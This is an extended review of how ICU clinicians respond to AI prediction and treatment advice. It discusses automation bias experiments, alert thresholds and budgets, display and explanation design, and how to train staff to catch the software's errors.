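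Seven of the 24 clinicians never let the software affect their decision, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Three either followed a recommendation completely or rejected it, and they followed it mainly when they were unsure. The other 12 did what the researchers call negotiating, which meant accepting the advice on one treatment but not the other, changing the dose, or delaying part of the plan. One clinician didn't object to a small dose of noradrenaline but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. Eleven of the 24 said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which shows whether more fluid is likely to help.

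Partial agreement complicates any count of how often clinicians "accept" advice. Clinicians chose the same combination as the software in about 42% of decisions when they saw its recommendation and in 33% when they had not seen it, so most of the apparent acceptance would have occurred anyway. The influence measure avoids this problem because it starts from the clinician's own dose. But it handles delay poorly, since the clinician who postponed the noradrenaline would score 0 for that drug at noon and perhaps 1 at two o'clock.

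### When physicians did better than the advice

The 2023 cases had no agreed right answer, so nobody could tell whether negotiating led to better treatment. The same group addressed this in a larger experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). They gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six written cases each. Five experienced intensive care doctors had already rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case, and the researchers counted a decision as best if it had the top rating.

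The advice came from a working model that finds 100 similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On past records, its recommendations appeared better than the original clinicians' decisions overall, but not in several kinds of complex case. The experiment used only complex cases, so poor advice was common. Each physician received one of three kinds of advice, except in one randomly chosen case, where the software gave none.

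| Advice | Best treatment chosen | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians with a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself, so they were clearly not following it blindly. That does not show that it helped them, because the relevant comparison for a hospital is between 56.3% with the recommendation and 47.1% with no advice, and that difference was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was between showing a single recommendation and showing options to avoid. The evidence for that difference was much stronger in the paper's main analysis (p = 0.002) than in the preregistered one, which used the full range of expert ratings (p = 0.049).

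The recommendation also caused some over-reliance. Physicians who saw it chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly different for good and poor advice. Many physicians chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan, which seems to have protected the overall result. When the advice was poor, they did this in 38.8% of cases, compared with 25.5% without advice, although chance could explain the rise. These neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be best than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call choosing a neighbouring treatment "advice adaptation" and suggest that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient. Seven physicians wrote that the software had made them think harder, and five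 of those had seen a single recommendation.

But a physician who adjusts the advice slightly, without understanding what is wrong with it, could also reach the best treatment by luck if it is next to the recommended one. The same adjustment would still lead to a poor decision if the best treatment were several steps away. Physicians given good advice chose neighbouring treatments less often than unaided physicians did, which suggests some real judgement. With only six cases, though, it is hard to know how much of the benefit depended on the best treatments being close to the recommended ones.

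Warnings also caused errors. When the list of options to avoid included a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

Direct recommendations had a worse effect in an experiment outside intensive care. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without advice, but direct recommendations from a biased algorithm led both groups to choose the police more often for African Americans. Participants had only two choices, so they could not adapt the advice as the sepsis physicians did.

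### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps guide next steps. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

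Inexperienced radiologists assigned the right category to 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists got 81% and 25% right, and the most experienced got 82% and 46%, though there were only five radiologists in that last group.

Wrong advice may not have caused the whole fall from 80% to 20%, because the 80% is accuracy with a correct suggestion, not accuracy without any (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). If inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own, then wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and correct advice raised it by 20.

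Two other imaging experiments did measure unaided performance. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with software and once without. When the software marked an aneurysm by mistake, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 23% of readings, compared with 63% without its help. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times. The groups were small, with 30 readings each, so this doesn't prove that experience protects readers completely.

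In the other experiment, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the software had missed, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Their median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it, so they made omission errors even though each image was in front of them. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it suggests that the absence of a mark can reassure people who are actively looking.

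### Why the results differ

The advice was wrong about as often in the London simulation as in the mammography experiment, so the error rate can't explain why the London doctors resisted wrong advice so much better. The two studies differed in several other ways.

| | Sepsis simulation (Festor and colleagues) | Mammography (Dratsch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 2 of 6 | 12 of 40 |
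| Type of error | Extreme dose | Wrong category |
| Own answer first | Yes | No, one rating made with the suggestion |
| Correct advice at the start | 1 patient | 10 mammograms |
| What counted as success | Stopping the treatment | Choosing the correct category |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A doctor who stopped a dangerous dose but moved a quarter of the way towards it counted as a success, while a radiologist who moved one category in the wrong direction counted as a failure. The simulation results would probably be less reassuring if the researchers had scored the final doses against a correct one.

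Much of the rest probably depends on how obvious the error was. Doctors notice an extreme dose even though they disagree about the right one, whereas a wrong category can look plausible on an ambiguous image. Other experiments fit this explanation. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that software for pathologists improved their results overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, where unaided physicians chose an average of almost eight different treatments per case, physicians were drawn to poor advice about as much as to good advice. Experience would help because experts recognize more errors. An ICU should therefore worry more about plausible but wrong suggestions than about a tenfold overdose, which it should expect its staff to catch.

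Making a judgement before seeing the advice may also protect clinicians. A doctor who has just decided on a dose of 0.10 can compare that dose with a suggestion of 0.90, while a radiologist who sees the suggestion first may look for reasons to agree with it. However, the physicians in the 2026 experiment did not have to enter their own plan first and still did much better than the advice. None of these experiments compared people who committed to an answer first with people who did not. Researchers can calculate a suggestion's influence only if they ask for an initial dose, and asking for it may make the doctor more resistant to the suggestion. On a unit where the suggestion appears beside the patient's data from the start, its influence could therefore be greater than such experiments show.

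The radiologists also had more reason to trust the system, because it had just been right ten times in a row. In the 1993 flight simulation, people missed more faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant. But neither the sepsis nor the mammography researchers varied how much correct advice came before the wrong advice, so their results can't separate its effect from those of other factors. A proper test would give half of the participants a long run of correct suggestions and the other half an early error, then show both groups the same wrong suggestion.

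The warning that the sepsis software was untested probably explains less. *Responsible Use* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

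In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from software or from a human expert. Exaggerated respect for machines therefore does not fully explain the harm from wrong advice.

### From one decision to weeks of use

Participants in these experiments had little to do but respond to the advice in front of them. A doctor in an ICU may not look at the screen for three hours, so we can learn little from the results about how often she would check it or how carefully she would read the fortieth suggestion of the week. The advice was also wrong far more often than it should be in working software, and simulator research on reliable automation suggests that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

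Continuous suggestions can also have a cumulative effect. If the software keeps suggesting 0.30, a doctor who starts at 0.10 and moves a quarter of the remaining distance each hour will get steadily closer to 0.30.

| | Start | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Each step looks cautious, with an influence of only 0.25, but after four hours she has moved 68% of the way to the software's dose. If several doctors make the changes across a handover, they may all fail to notice how far the dose has moved from the original plan.

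The patient's response could stop this drift. If the dose is too high, the blood pressure rises above its target, and the nurse can turn the drug down. Doctors in a one-decision experiment never get this feedback, so they might handle a wrong suggestion better in practice than in the simulation. But some harm appears too late to prompt a correction. A patient who receives slightly too much fluid every hour may look fine until the next day. Festor and colleagues considered including several decisions per patient but decided against it because there would have been too many possible scenarios to compare.

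Over months, the doctor's first judgement may change. Suppose the software regularly recommends more noradrenaline than she used to give, and she gradually moves towards its doses. Her initial dose is now 0.28 instead of 0.10, and she keeps it at 0.28 when the software recommends 0.30. The measured influence is 0, although the software has almost completely determined her decision. To detect this, a unit needs a record of what its doctors prescribed for similar patients before it introduced the software.

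## Choosing the display and the alert rules

A hospital that buys prediction software can rarely change the model, but it can usually decide whether the output appears as a message or as a number on a screen, who receives it, what threshold triggers an alert, and when alerts repeat. Researchers have tested few of these choices in intensive care, so a unit has to use evidence from wards, emergency departments and experiments with written cases, and do some calculations of its own.

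### Interrupting staff or waiting for them to look

In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) reviewed models that hospitals had put into use and found that pop-up messages were the most common form of alert. A nurse has to respond to a pop-up, even if only to close it. In the review's worst example, an early warning score produced 175,357 messages on wards at two Duke University hospitals. Some patients set off more than 100 in a day. Nurses ignored 86% of the messages, and the hospitals saw no clear change in deaths or transfers to intensive care.

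COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, interrupted staff far less. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, tested it in two emergency departments, where each nurse got an average of 1.65 pop-ups a month. Nurses closed only about 6% of them without choosing a response. The two hospital systems also differed in other ways, but a nurse probably could not give proper attention to 100 messages a day about one patient.

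It is less certain that COMPOSER's alerts saved lives. Deaths among patients with sepsis fell from 10.3% before the alerts to 9.5% afterwards. Boussina and colleagues report a larger reduction, 1.9 percentage points, because their statistical model predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alerts. More than half of the reported reduction therefore depends on that predicted rise. Both departments used the alerts, so the study had no comparison group from the same months, and mortality fell significantly at only one department.

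Passive displays have a mixed record too. Mortality was lower with the CONCERN icon, but the CoMET display on heart wards made no measurable difference. One possible reason is that nurses and doctors saw the CONCERN icon on the patient list whenever they logged in. In an ICU, it seems sensible to interrupt staff only when somebody should act within minutes, and to show a 12-hour risk prediction on a screen that staff already open many times a shift.

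### Who receives the alert

Boussina and colleagues sent the alert to nurses because nurses open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and never see a message that appears only in an open chart. This argument is weaker in intensive care. In the ICUs that Bienefeld observed, a resident oversaw at most five patients. A better reason to alert ICU nurses first is that they are the most likely to be at the bedside.

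In San Diego, nurses answered over half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. Patients whose nurses gave that answer got antibiotics sooner. For one example patient, the estimated time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse gave that answer and 14.5 hours if the nurse answered "no infection suspected". But nurses presumably called doctors about the patients who looked septic, and those patients would have got antibiotics sooner anyway.

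The San Diego rule also had a weakness that an ICU should look for in its own system. The message appeared only when a nurse opened the patient's chart, so it could not alert staff to a patient they were all neglecting.

Some hospitals alert a whole team. Amusa and colleagues describe a surgical ICU where nurses could use a sepsis alert to page the resident, the pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside. Time to antibiotics for patients with septic shock fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6 hours. However, the study was small, compared its patients with earlier patients, and could not separate the effect of the alert from the effect of bringing a pharmacist to the bedside.

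At Duke University Hospital, rapid response nurses watch a dashboard of emergency department patients at high risk of sepsis. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) suggests that such a central team, working alongside normal care, could reduce automation bias. This is plausible because a bedside nurse who never sees the score can't be falsely reassured by a low one. The drawback is that the person who knows the patient best hears about the score last. Whether alerts go to a central team or to the bedside, the unit should name one person who must respond and set a time after which the alert goes to somebody else, because if several people get the same alert, each may assume that another has responded.

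### The threshold and the alert budget

In the example of 1,000 patient-shifts with 30 events, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% gave 121 alerts and 6 missed events. Suppose a higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 65% and raises specificity to 95%. The software now gives about 68 alerts and misses 10 or 11 events. The positive predictive value rises from 20% to 29%.

By raising the threshold, the unit has removed about 48 false alerts but missed four or five more events, which is roughly 11 fewer false alerts for each extra miss. If each check takes five minutes, checking 11 false alerts takes just under an hour. Most ICUs would probably spend an hour to find one more deteriorating patient, so on staff time alone the lower threshold is better. The higher threshold may still be justified because staff also learn to respond slowly when they get false alerts, but nobody knows how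 many minutes to add to the calculation for that effect.

The new threshold also changes what each output means. For a patient whose risk a doctor puts at 30%, an alert now raises that estimate to 85% instead of 77%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to 14% instead of 9%. Both new figures still assume that the alert is new evidence. A unit that moves the threshold has to tell staff that an alert is now stronger evidence than before and the absence of an alert is weaker evidence.

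A unit can choose its alert rule by starting from the number of alerts its nurses can handle, rather than from sensitivity. According to the protocol for the ward trial of CoMET, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, the researchers set the alert at a score rise of 2 within three hours, partly to avoid alert fatigue. In past records, such a rise occurred two or three times per ward per day, which they equate to about one alert per nurse every three shifts.

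An ICU could use that as its alert budget. If each nurse has two patients, 1,000 patient-shifts are 500 nurse-shifts, and the budget allows 167 alerts. Both thresholds stay within the budget if each flagged patient sets off only one alert per shift, but not if the software repeats alerts, as in the earlier example where each true alert sounded three times and each false one eight times.

| Threshold | Repeats | Alerts | Alerts per nurse | Missed events |
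|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (80%, 90%) | No | 121 | 1 every 4 shifts | 6 |
| Higher (65%, 95%) | No | 68 | 1 every 7 shifts | 10–11 |
| Lower (80%, 90%) | Yes | 848 | 1.7 per shift | 6 |
| Higher (65%, 95%) | Yes | About 450 | 0.9 per shift | 10–11 |

If alerts repeat, raising the threshold still leaves the unit at nearly three times its alert budget, and the unit misses more events. Stopping the repeats brings the load within budget at either threshold. At the lower threshold, it also leaves 46 spare alerts, which the unit could use for second alerts on patients who keep getting worse. So when nurses complain about too many alerts, the unit should count how many patients those alerts come from before it changes the threshold.

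One alert every three shifts is a projection for heart wards, and nobody has shown that it is the right load for an ICU nurse. At that rate, a nurse who works 15 shifts a month would get five alerts, three times as many as the San Diego nurses got. An ICU may struggle to keep alerts even that low. When Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on ICU records from a second hospital, it gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour. In a 20-bed unit with ten nurses per shift, that comes to about 21 false alarms a day, or two per nurse every three shifts, not counting true alarms.

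To apply a budget, the unit can run the software silently on its own patients, count the messages staff would have received, and pick the lowest threshold that stays within the budget. (The San Diego team ran COMPOSER silently at first, while physicians reviewed its output.) Someone should then read the records of the patients the software missed at that threshold. If there are too many, the unit needs a better model or more staff time, because lowering the threshold would exceed the budget.

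### A high score or a rising one

A rule based on the level of a score keeps flagging the sickest patients, whom ICU staff already watch closely. A rule based on a rise in the score flags changes, which staff are less likely to know about already. But it won't flag a patient just for arriving very ill, and it can miss slow decline. For example, a CoMET score that climbs steadily from 1 to 4 over six hours never rises by 2 within three hours. The rule in the Virginia paediatric ICU covers both cases because a score above 4 is enough to trigger an alert by itself.

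The same rise in percentage points can also be a different relative increase in risk. Going from 1 to 3 triples a child's risk, while going from 6 to 8 increases it by a third.

There is little evidence on which rule works better. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* (Pan, Dowding and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from outside intensive care, and most of the systems simply gave an alert when a vital sign crossed a fixed limit. A unit could learn more by applying both rules to its own records of last year's patients, with each rule set to catch the same number of events, and seeing which gives fewer alerts.

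### Repeats and snoozing

After a nurse responded to an alert, COMPOSER paused alerts for that patient. The pause lasted eight hours if she chose "no infection suspected", and 12 hours if she said that she would notify a doctor or that treatment was under way.

These periods look too long for an ICU. Twelve hours is longer than a shift, so the next nurse may take over a patient without knowing that the software can't give an alert. The eight-hour silence is probably riskier, because it covers the patients about whom the nurse and the software disagree. If the nurse is wrong, she won't get another alert about that patient for the rest of her shift. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, an eight-hour mute also made the model's remaining predictions barely better than chance.

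A snooze could instead end early when the score rises by a further set amount or the laboratory posts a new result. Ending snoozes early would use some of the 46 spare alerts, and the rule still needs testing. The display should show who muted the alert, when and why.

### One number or a trend

A patient whose respiratory score has fallen from 5 to 3 in two hours needs a different plan from one whose score has risen from 1 to 3. If the display shows only the current score, the nurse has to remember the earlier one or look it up. The displayed trend also has to cover enough time. CoMET's three-hour tail shows a sudden change well, but not a slow climb over a whole shift.

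Clinicians seem to want to see trends in a patient's risk. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, developed a system for kidney specialists and obstetricians, who had rejected single risk scores for lacking the "narrative context" of a disease. The system showed the patient's risk over successive visits, the factors behind it and a written recommendation. Sixteen clinicians worked through cases with and without the system. They reported less mental effort and more confidence in their diagnoses when they used it, but they were no more accurate.

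More confidence without more accuracy is not clearly an improvement. We also can't tell from the experiment what the trend contributed, because the clinicians got everything at once. They were judging chronic illness and pregnancy over successive visits, not patients in intensive care. The argument for showing trends in intensive care is still based mainly on how nurses have to use a score.

### Explanations

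Many systems also show reasons for a prediction. In theory, a doctor who sees a bad reason will reject the prediction, and US regulatory guidance has called for explanations partly on those grounds.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the theory outside intensive care, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. After judging some cases without help, each participant saw three predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw explanations, in the form of coloured heatmaps laid over the chest X-ray to show which parts had influenced the model.

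One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps explaining its predictions highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these older patients. A clinician who understood the heatmap could have seen that the model was using bone density to diagnose a lung infection, but most apparently did not. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The 2.3-point difference was not significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations may therefore help a little, but they clearly did not undo the harm.

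The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with AI software. When the software's advice was correct, it improved their accuracy, and adding a heatmap-like explanation produced almost no further improvement.

| Experiment | No software | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
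| Respiratory failure, accurate model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence from intensive care. In the study, 86 ICU doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients with sepsis, whose cases they viewed on a computer. They saw some cases without advice, and others with either other doctors' prescriptions, an AI system's dose, or that dose and a list of the factors that had influenced it most. Compared with prescriptions made without advice, fluid rates differed by an average of 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the AI's dose, and by 85 ml an hour when they also saw the explanation. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms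 per kilogram per minute, with or without the explanation.

Nobody knew the right dose for these patients, so the experiment shows only that the explanation did not make the advice more persuasive. That could be good, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong dose would do harm. Some doctors commented that the listed factors made no physiological sense. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether they moved towards the suggested dose.

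The eye-tracking data from the London simulation weakly support this. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) showed 19 ICU doctors four explanations at once: similar past cases, the expected benefit of alternative treatments, predicted mortality and the most influential factors. Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Each explanation got 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference the study was too small to confirm or rule out. Here too, doctors did not look more at the explanations they rated as more useful.

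A unit should therefore not choose a display because staff like its explanations or feel more confident using them. The 2026 review *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians more confident but no more accurate, much as Zhu and colleagues found.

Explanations are easier to justify before the software reaches the bedside. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of death in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. The sign was accurate in the old records, but the predictions would go wrong in a hospital where priests visited more patients. A team that examines the model for a week can find such a flaw, but a nurse who has two minutes with an alert probably can't.

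At the bedside, a short list of what changed may still be worth showing, because it lets staff see whether the alert contains anything new to them. None of these experiments tested explanations for that purpose. To check whether staff read the explanations, a unit could use a method from the insulin study *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons so that they no longer made sense and did not tell the doctors. If staff find scrambled reasons as convincing as real ones, the explanations are not informing their decisions.

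### Old, missing or unfamiliar data

A sepsis model may give a patient a low score because staff have taken few measurements. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that such a score can create false confidence, and they designed COMPOSER to withhold it. Before making a prediction, the software uses a method called conformal prediction to compare the patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data don't resemble either group closely enough, because of an error, missing results or an unusual patient, it labels the case "indeterminate".

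On ICU records from the second hospital, COMPOSER gave 85% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than a simpler neural network using the same data. Withholding predictions may explain only part of this reduction, because the two models also differed in other ways. The positive predictive value hardly changed, at 24% compared with 23%. That seems inconsistent with so many fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity, unless the researchers counted the two measures differently.

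In the ICU records, COMPOSER labelled about a quarter of the results for patients without sepsis as indeterminate, compared with about 13% of those from periods when sepsis was approaching. With hourly scores, a nurse with two patients would see about four indeterminate results in an eight-hour shift, which is too many for pop-ups. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how staff should treat patients with indeterminate results differently from those with low scores. They suggest separating indeterminate results by cause, so that missing data, for example, could lead to a request for more tests.

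Staff may well read a withheld prediction as good news. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of respiratory failure like those in the 2023 experiment. In the cases the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time unaided and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. A second group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of the wrong predictions. Their accuracy fell between those two figures, but they left out needed treatments significantly more often than clinicians working without software. This effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice.

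This happened even though every clinician in that group had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The withholding was also unrealistically good, because the researchers knew the diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. Real software can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong. The participants mostly worked on general wards, and nobody has run the experiment with ICU staff, but there is no obvious reason why they would be unaffected.

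When data are missing or too old, a blank space or a grey icon is not enough. In the San Diego emergency departments, nurses got a message only when the score was above the threshold, so an indeterminate result presumably looked the same to them as a low risk. The display could instead replace the number with an instruction, such as "No score: no blood count since 05:00. Examine the patient." It should also show the age of the oldest important measurement beside every score.

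### Deciding before seeing the advice

Hospitals can also make clinicians record their own judgement before the software shows its output. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which seventy physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through written diagnostic cases with a version of the language model GPT-4. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other wrote down its own answers, then saw the AI's opinion and a comparison of the two.

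Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by about 9 points. Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds among physicians who followed the instructions. Six of the 43 physicians in the answer-first group did not follow them on every case, for instance by giving the AI the case without their own answers. The group otherwise accepted the procedure well, and 95% said they would use the tool in their daily work.

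The trial does not show whether judging a case before seeing the AI's advice protects physicians against wrong advice, because the advice was good. The AI alone did at least as well as the physicians did with its help, so anything that kept them closer to their own first answers was likely to lower their scores. A fair test would include cases where the AI is wrong. The AI's answers also seem to have shifted towards those the physicians pasted in, despite instructions to work independently. A risk score computed from vital signs avoids that problem, but a score like CONCERN's, which uses nurses' charting, may not.

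Patients may prefer this order too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about medical consultations were wary of doctors who used AI for diagnosis, unless the doctors had first made their own assessment.

Nobody can record a judgement before each of 96 scores a day. Recording one before a treatment suggestion is practical, since the doctor has to enter a dose anyway and the software can withhold its suggestion until she has. For a displayed score, a nurse could enter "stable", "unsure" or "worried" after her scheduled examinations, before the latest value appears. If each entry takes 30 seconds and she makes two a shift for each of two patients, this takes her two minutes a shift. An interruptive alert can't be held back until she records a judgement, because the alert itself shows that the risk is high. The software could hide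 the exact score until she has examined the patient, but not when the alert comes only four minutes before the blood pressure falls.

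## Designing and testing the training

Nurses learn something about false alerts on ordinary shifts but almost nothing about cases where the system fails to alert, so a course has to show them these missed cases. A workable order is to decide what each role must be able to do, teach how this particular system fails, practise on recorded patients, rehearse as a team with planted errors, supervise the first weeks of use, and repeat parts of the course when the software changes. Some of these steps have experimental support, though much of it comes from outside intensive care.

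### What each role must be able to do

*Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2024) divided ICU work into six core tasks and asked 19 data scientists and 61 ICU clinicians how much of each task AI should take on. Both groups wanted people and AI to share documentation, data analysis, prescribing and diagnosis, and wanted no AI in conversations with patients. They preferred to automate monitoring fully, with people troubleshooting. One data scientist argued that even if automated monitoring sometimes fails, "it's not that patients will die from this".

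Participants in the 1993 flight simulation were poor at catching rare faults while doing other work, and ICU clinicians acting as troubleshooters might be in much the same position. As long as the software only displays scores and alerts, the course should prepare nurses to keep monitoring patients themselves.

The division below is a proposal and has not been through a trial.

| Role | What the person must be able to do |
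|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Say which event the score predicts and how old its data are; examine before acting on it; call about a worrying patient whatever the score |
| Resident | Look for the cause of an alert; avoid counting the same evidence twice; accept, change or refuse a suggestion and give the reason |
| Attending physician | Settle disagreements; respond to a nurse's worry about a patient with a low score; decide when the unit should stop using the software |
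| Charge nurse | Choose between several flagged patients; notice muted alerts; make sure that one person responds to each alert |

Each entry describes something an observer can see. An observer can easily record whether a nurse calls a doctor about a child with flaring nostrils and a score of 1.3, but nobody can tell whether she has met the common course objective "Understands the limitations of AI."

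### Teaching how this system fails

In 2020, a team introduced the CoMET display in five ICUs and nine other units at two hospitals on the US east coast. The team's paper, *Principles for Real-World Implementation of Bedside Predictive Analytics Monitoring*, reports more than 100 sessions and meetings with clinicians. Everyone got the same introduction. Doctors and nurse practitioners then learned more about the science behind the scores and how to use them to decide whom to see first, while nurses and respiratory therapists had hands-on sessions. Teachers also discussed patients who were in the unit at the time and showed which measurements had changed their scores. Each unit agreed on how to respond to a given rise in a score. In one ICU, nurses started "as needed" treatments that doctors had already ordered, or paged the provider on call.

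Much of this is worth copying, especially the real cases and the separate sessions for different roles. But the team mainly wanted clinicians to trust and adopt the display, and the patient stories it presents as successes involve scores that were right. In one, a nurse specialist showed colleagues a patient whose score had been high for more than six hours before the diagnosis of sepsis. In follow-up sessions, clinicians brought in patients who had deteriorated and looked for early warnings they could have used.

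Cases like these come from the 24 true alerts in the 1,000 patient-shifts, so staff who study only them never see the 97 false alerts or the 6 missed events. The warnings also look more convincing in hindsight than they were, because nobody discusses the patients whose scores rose just as much that night but who were fine. A better course would draw cases from all four cells of that table.

The CoMET team also changed how it taught clinicians to interpret the scores. In 2015 the display's axes named specific events, such as intubation and haemorrhage, and clinicians were confused when a patient at high risk of intubation had trouble breathing but never needed a tube. The team began to teach the score as an index of instability as well, and later renamed the axes. Clinicians liked the change, but it makes errors harder to recognize, since most ICU patients are unstable in some way and almost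 any outcome confirms an alert. The course should therefore still name the events the developers trained the model to predict.

The *PM-IMPACCT* protocol for the ward trial of CoMET called for teaching clinicians what a rise on each axis represents and which diagnoses to consider, and for repeating the teaching throughout the study. Clinicians still chose which tests to order. The trial found no benefit from the display, but we can infer little about the teaching from this result because the researchers randomized rooms, not staff.

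Sepsis Watch, the system Duke uses, needs a different training plan because fewer people interpret its output. A rapid response nurse can review the output and then follow an agreed escalation pathway, as Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. That nurse needs thorough training in checking a score against the patient's record and in phoning a doctor who hasn't seen the score. The other staff mostly need to know who will call them, and that a patient may be septic even if nobody calls. Nguyen and colleagues report that this approach was associated with faster antibiotics, but it combined the model, the nurse's review and the pathway, so the improvement can't be attributed to training alone.

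Teachers should explain the specific failures of the software their unit has bought, such as the Epic model's unreliable scores before the first blood count or CoMET's reuse of old cuff pressures. Nurses won't learn about these from a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

General courses on AI may not protect clinicians well against AI errors. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately after wrong advice. The physicians, who worked in Pakistan, had learned what language models can do, how to word requests and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three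 of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If they did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, they averaged about 62% on the three with errors.

Neither that trial nor a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had an untrained comparison group. In the 2026 trial, three of the six recommendations were again wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

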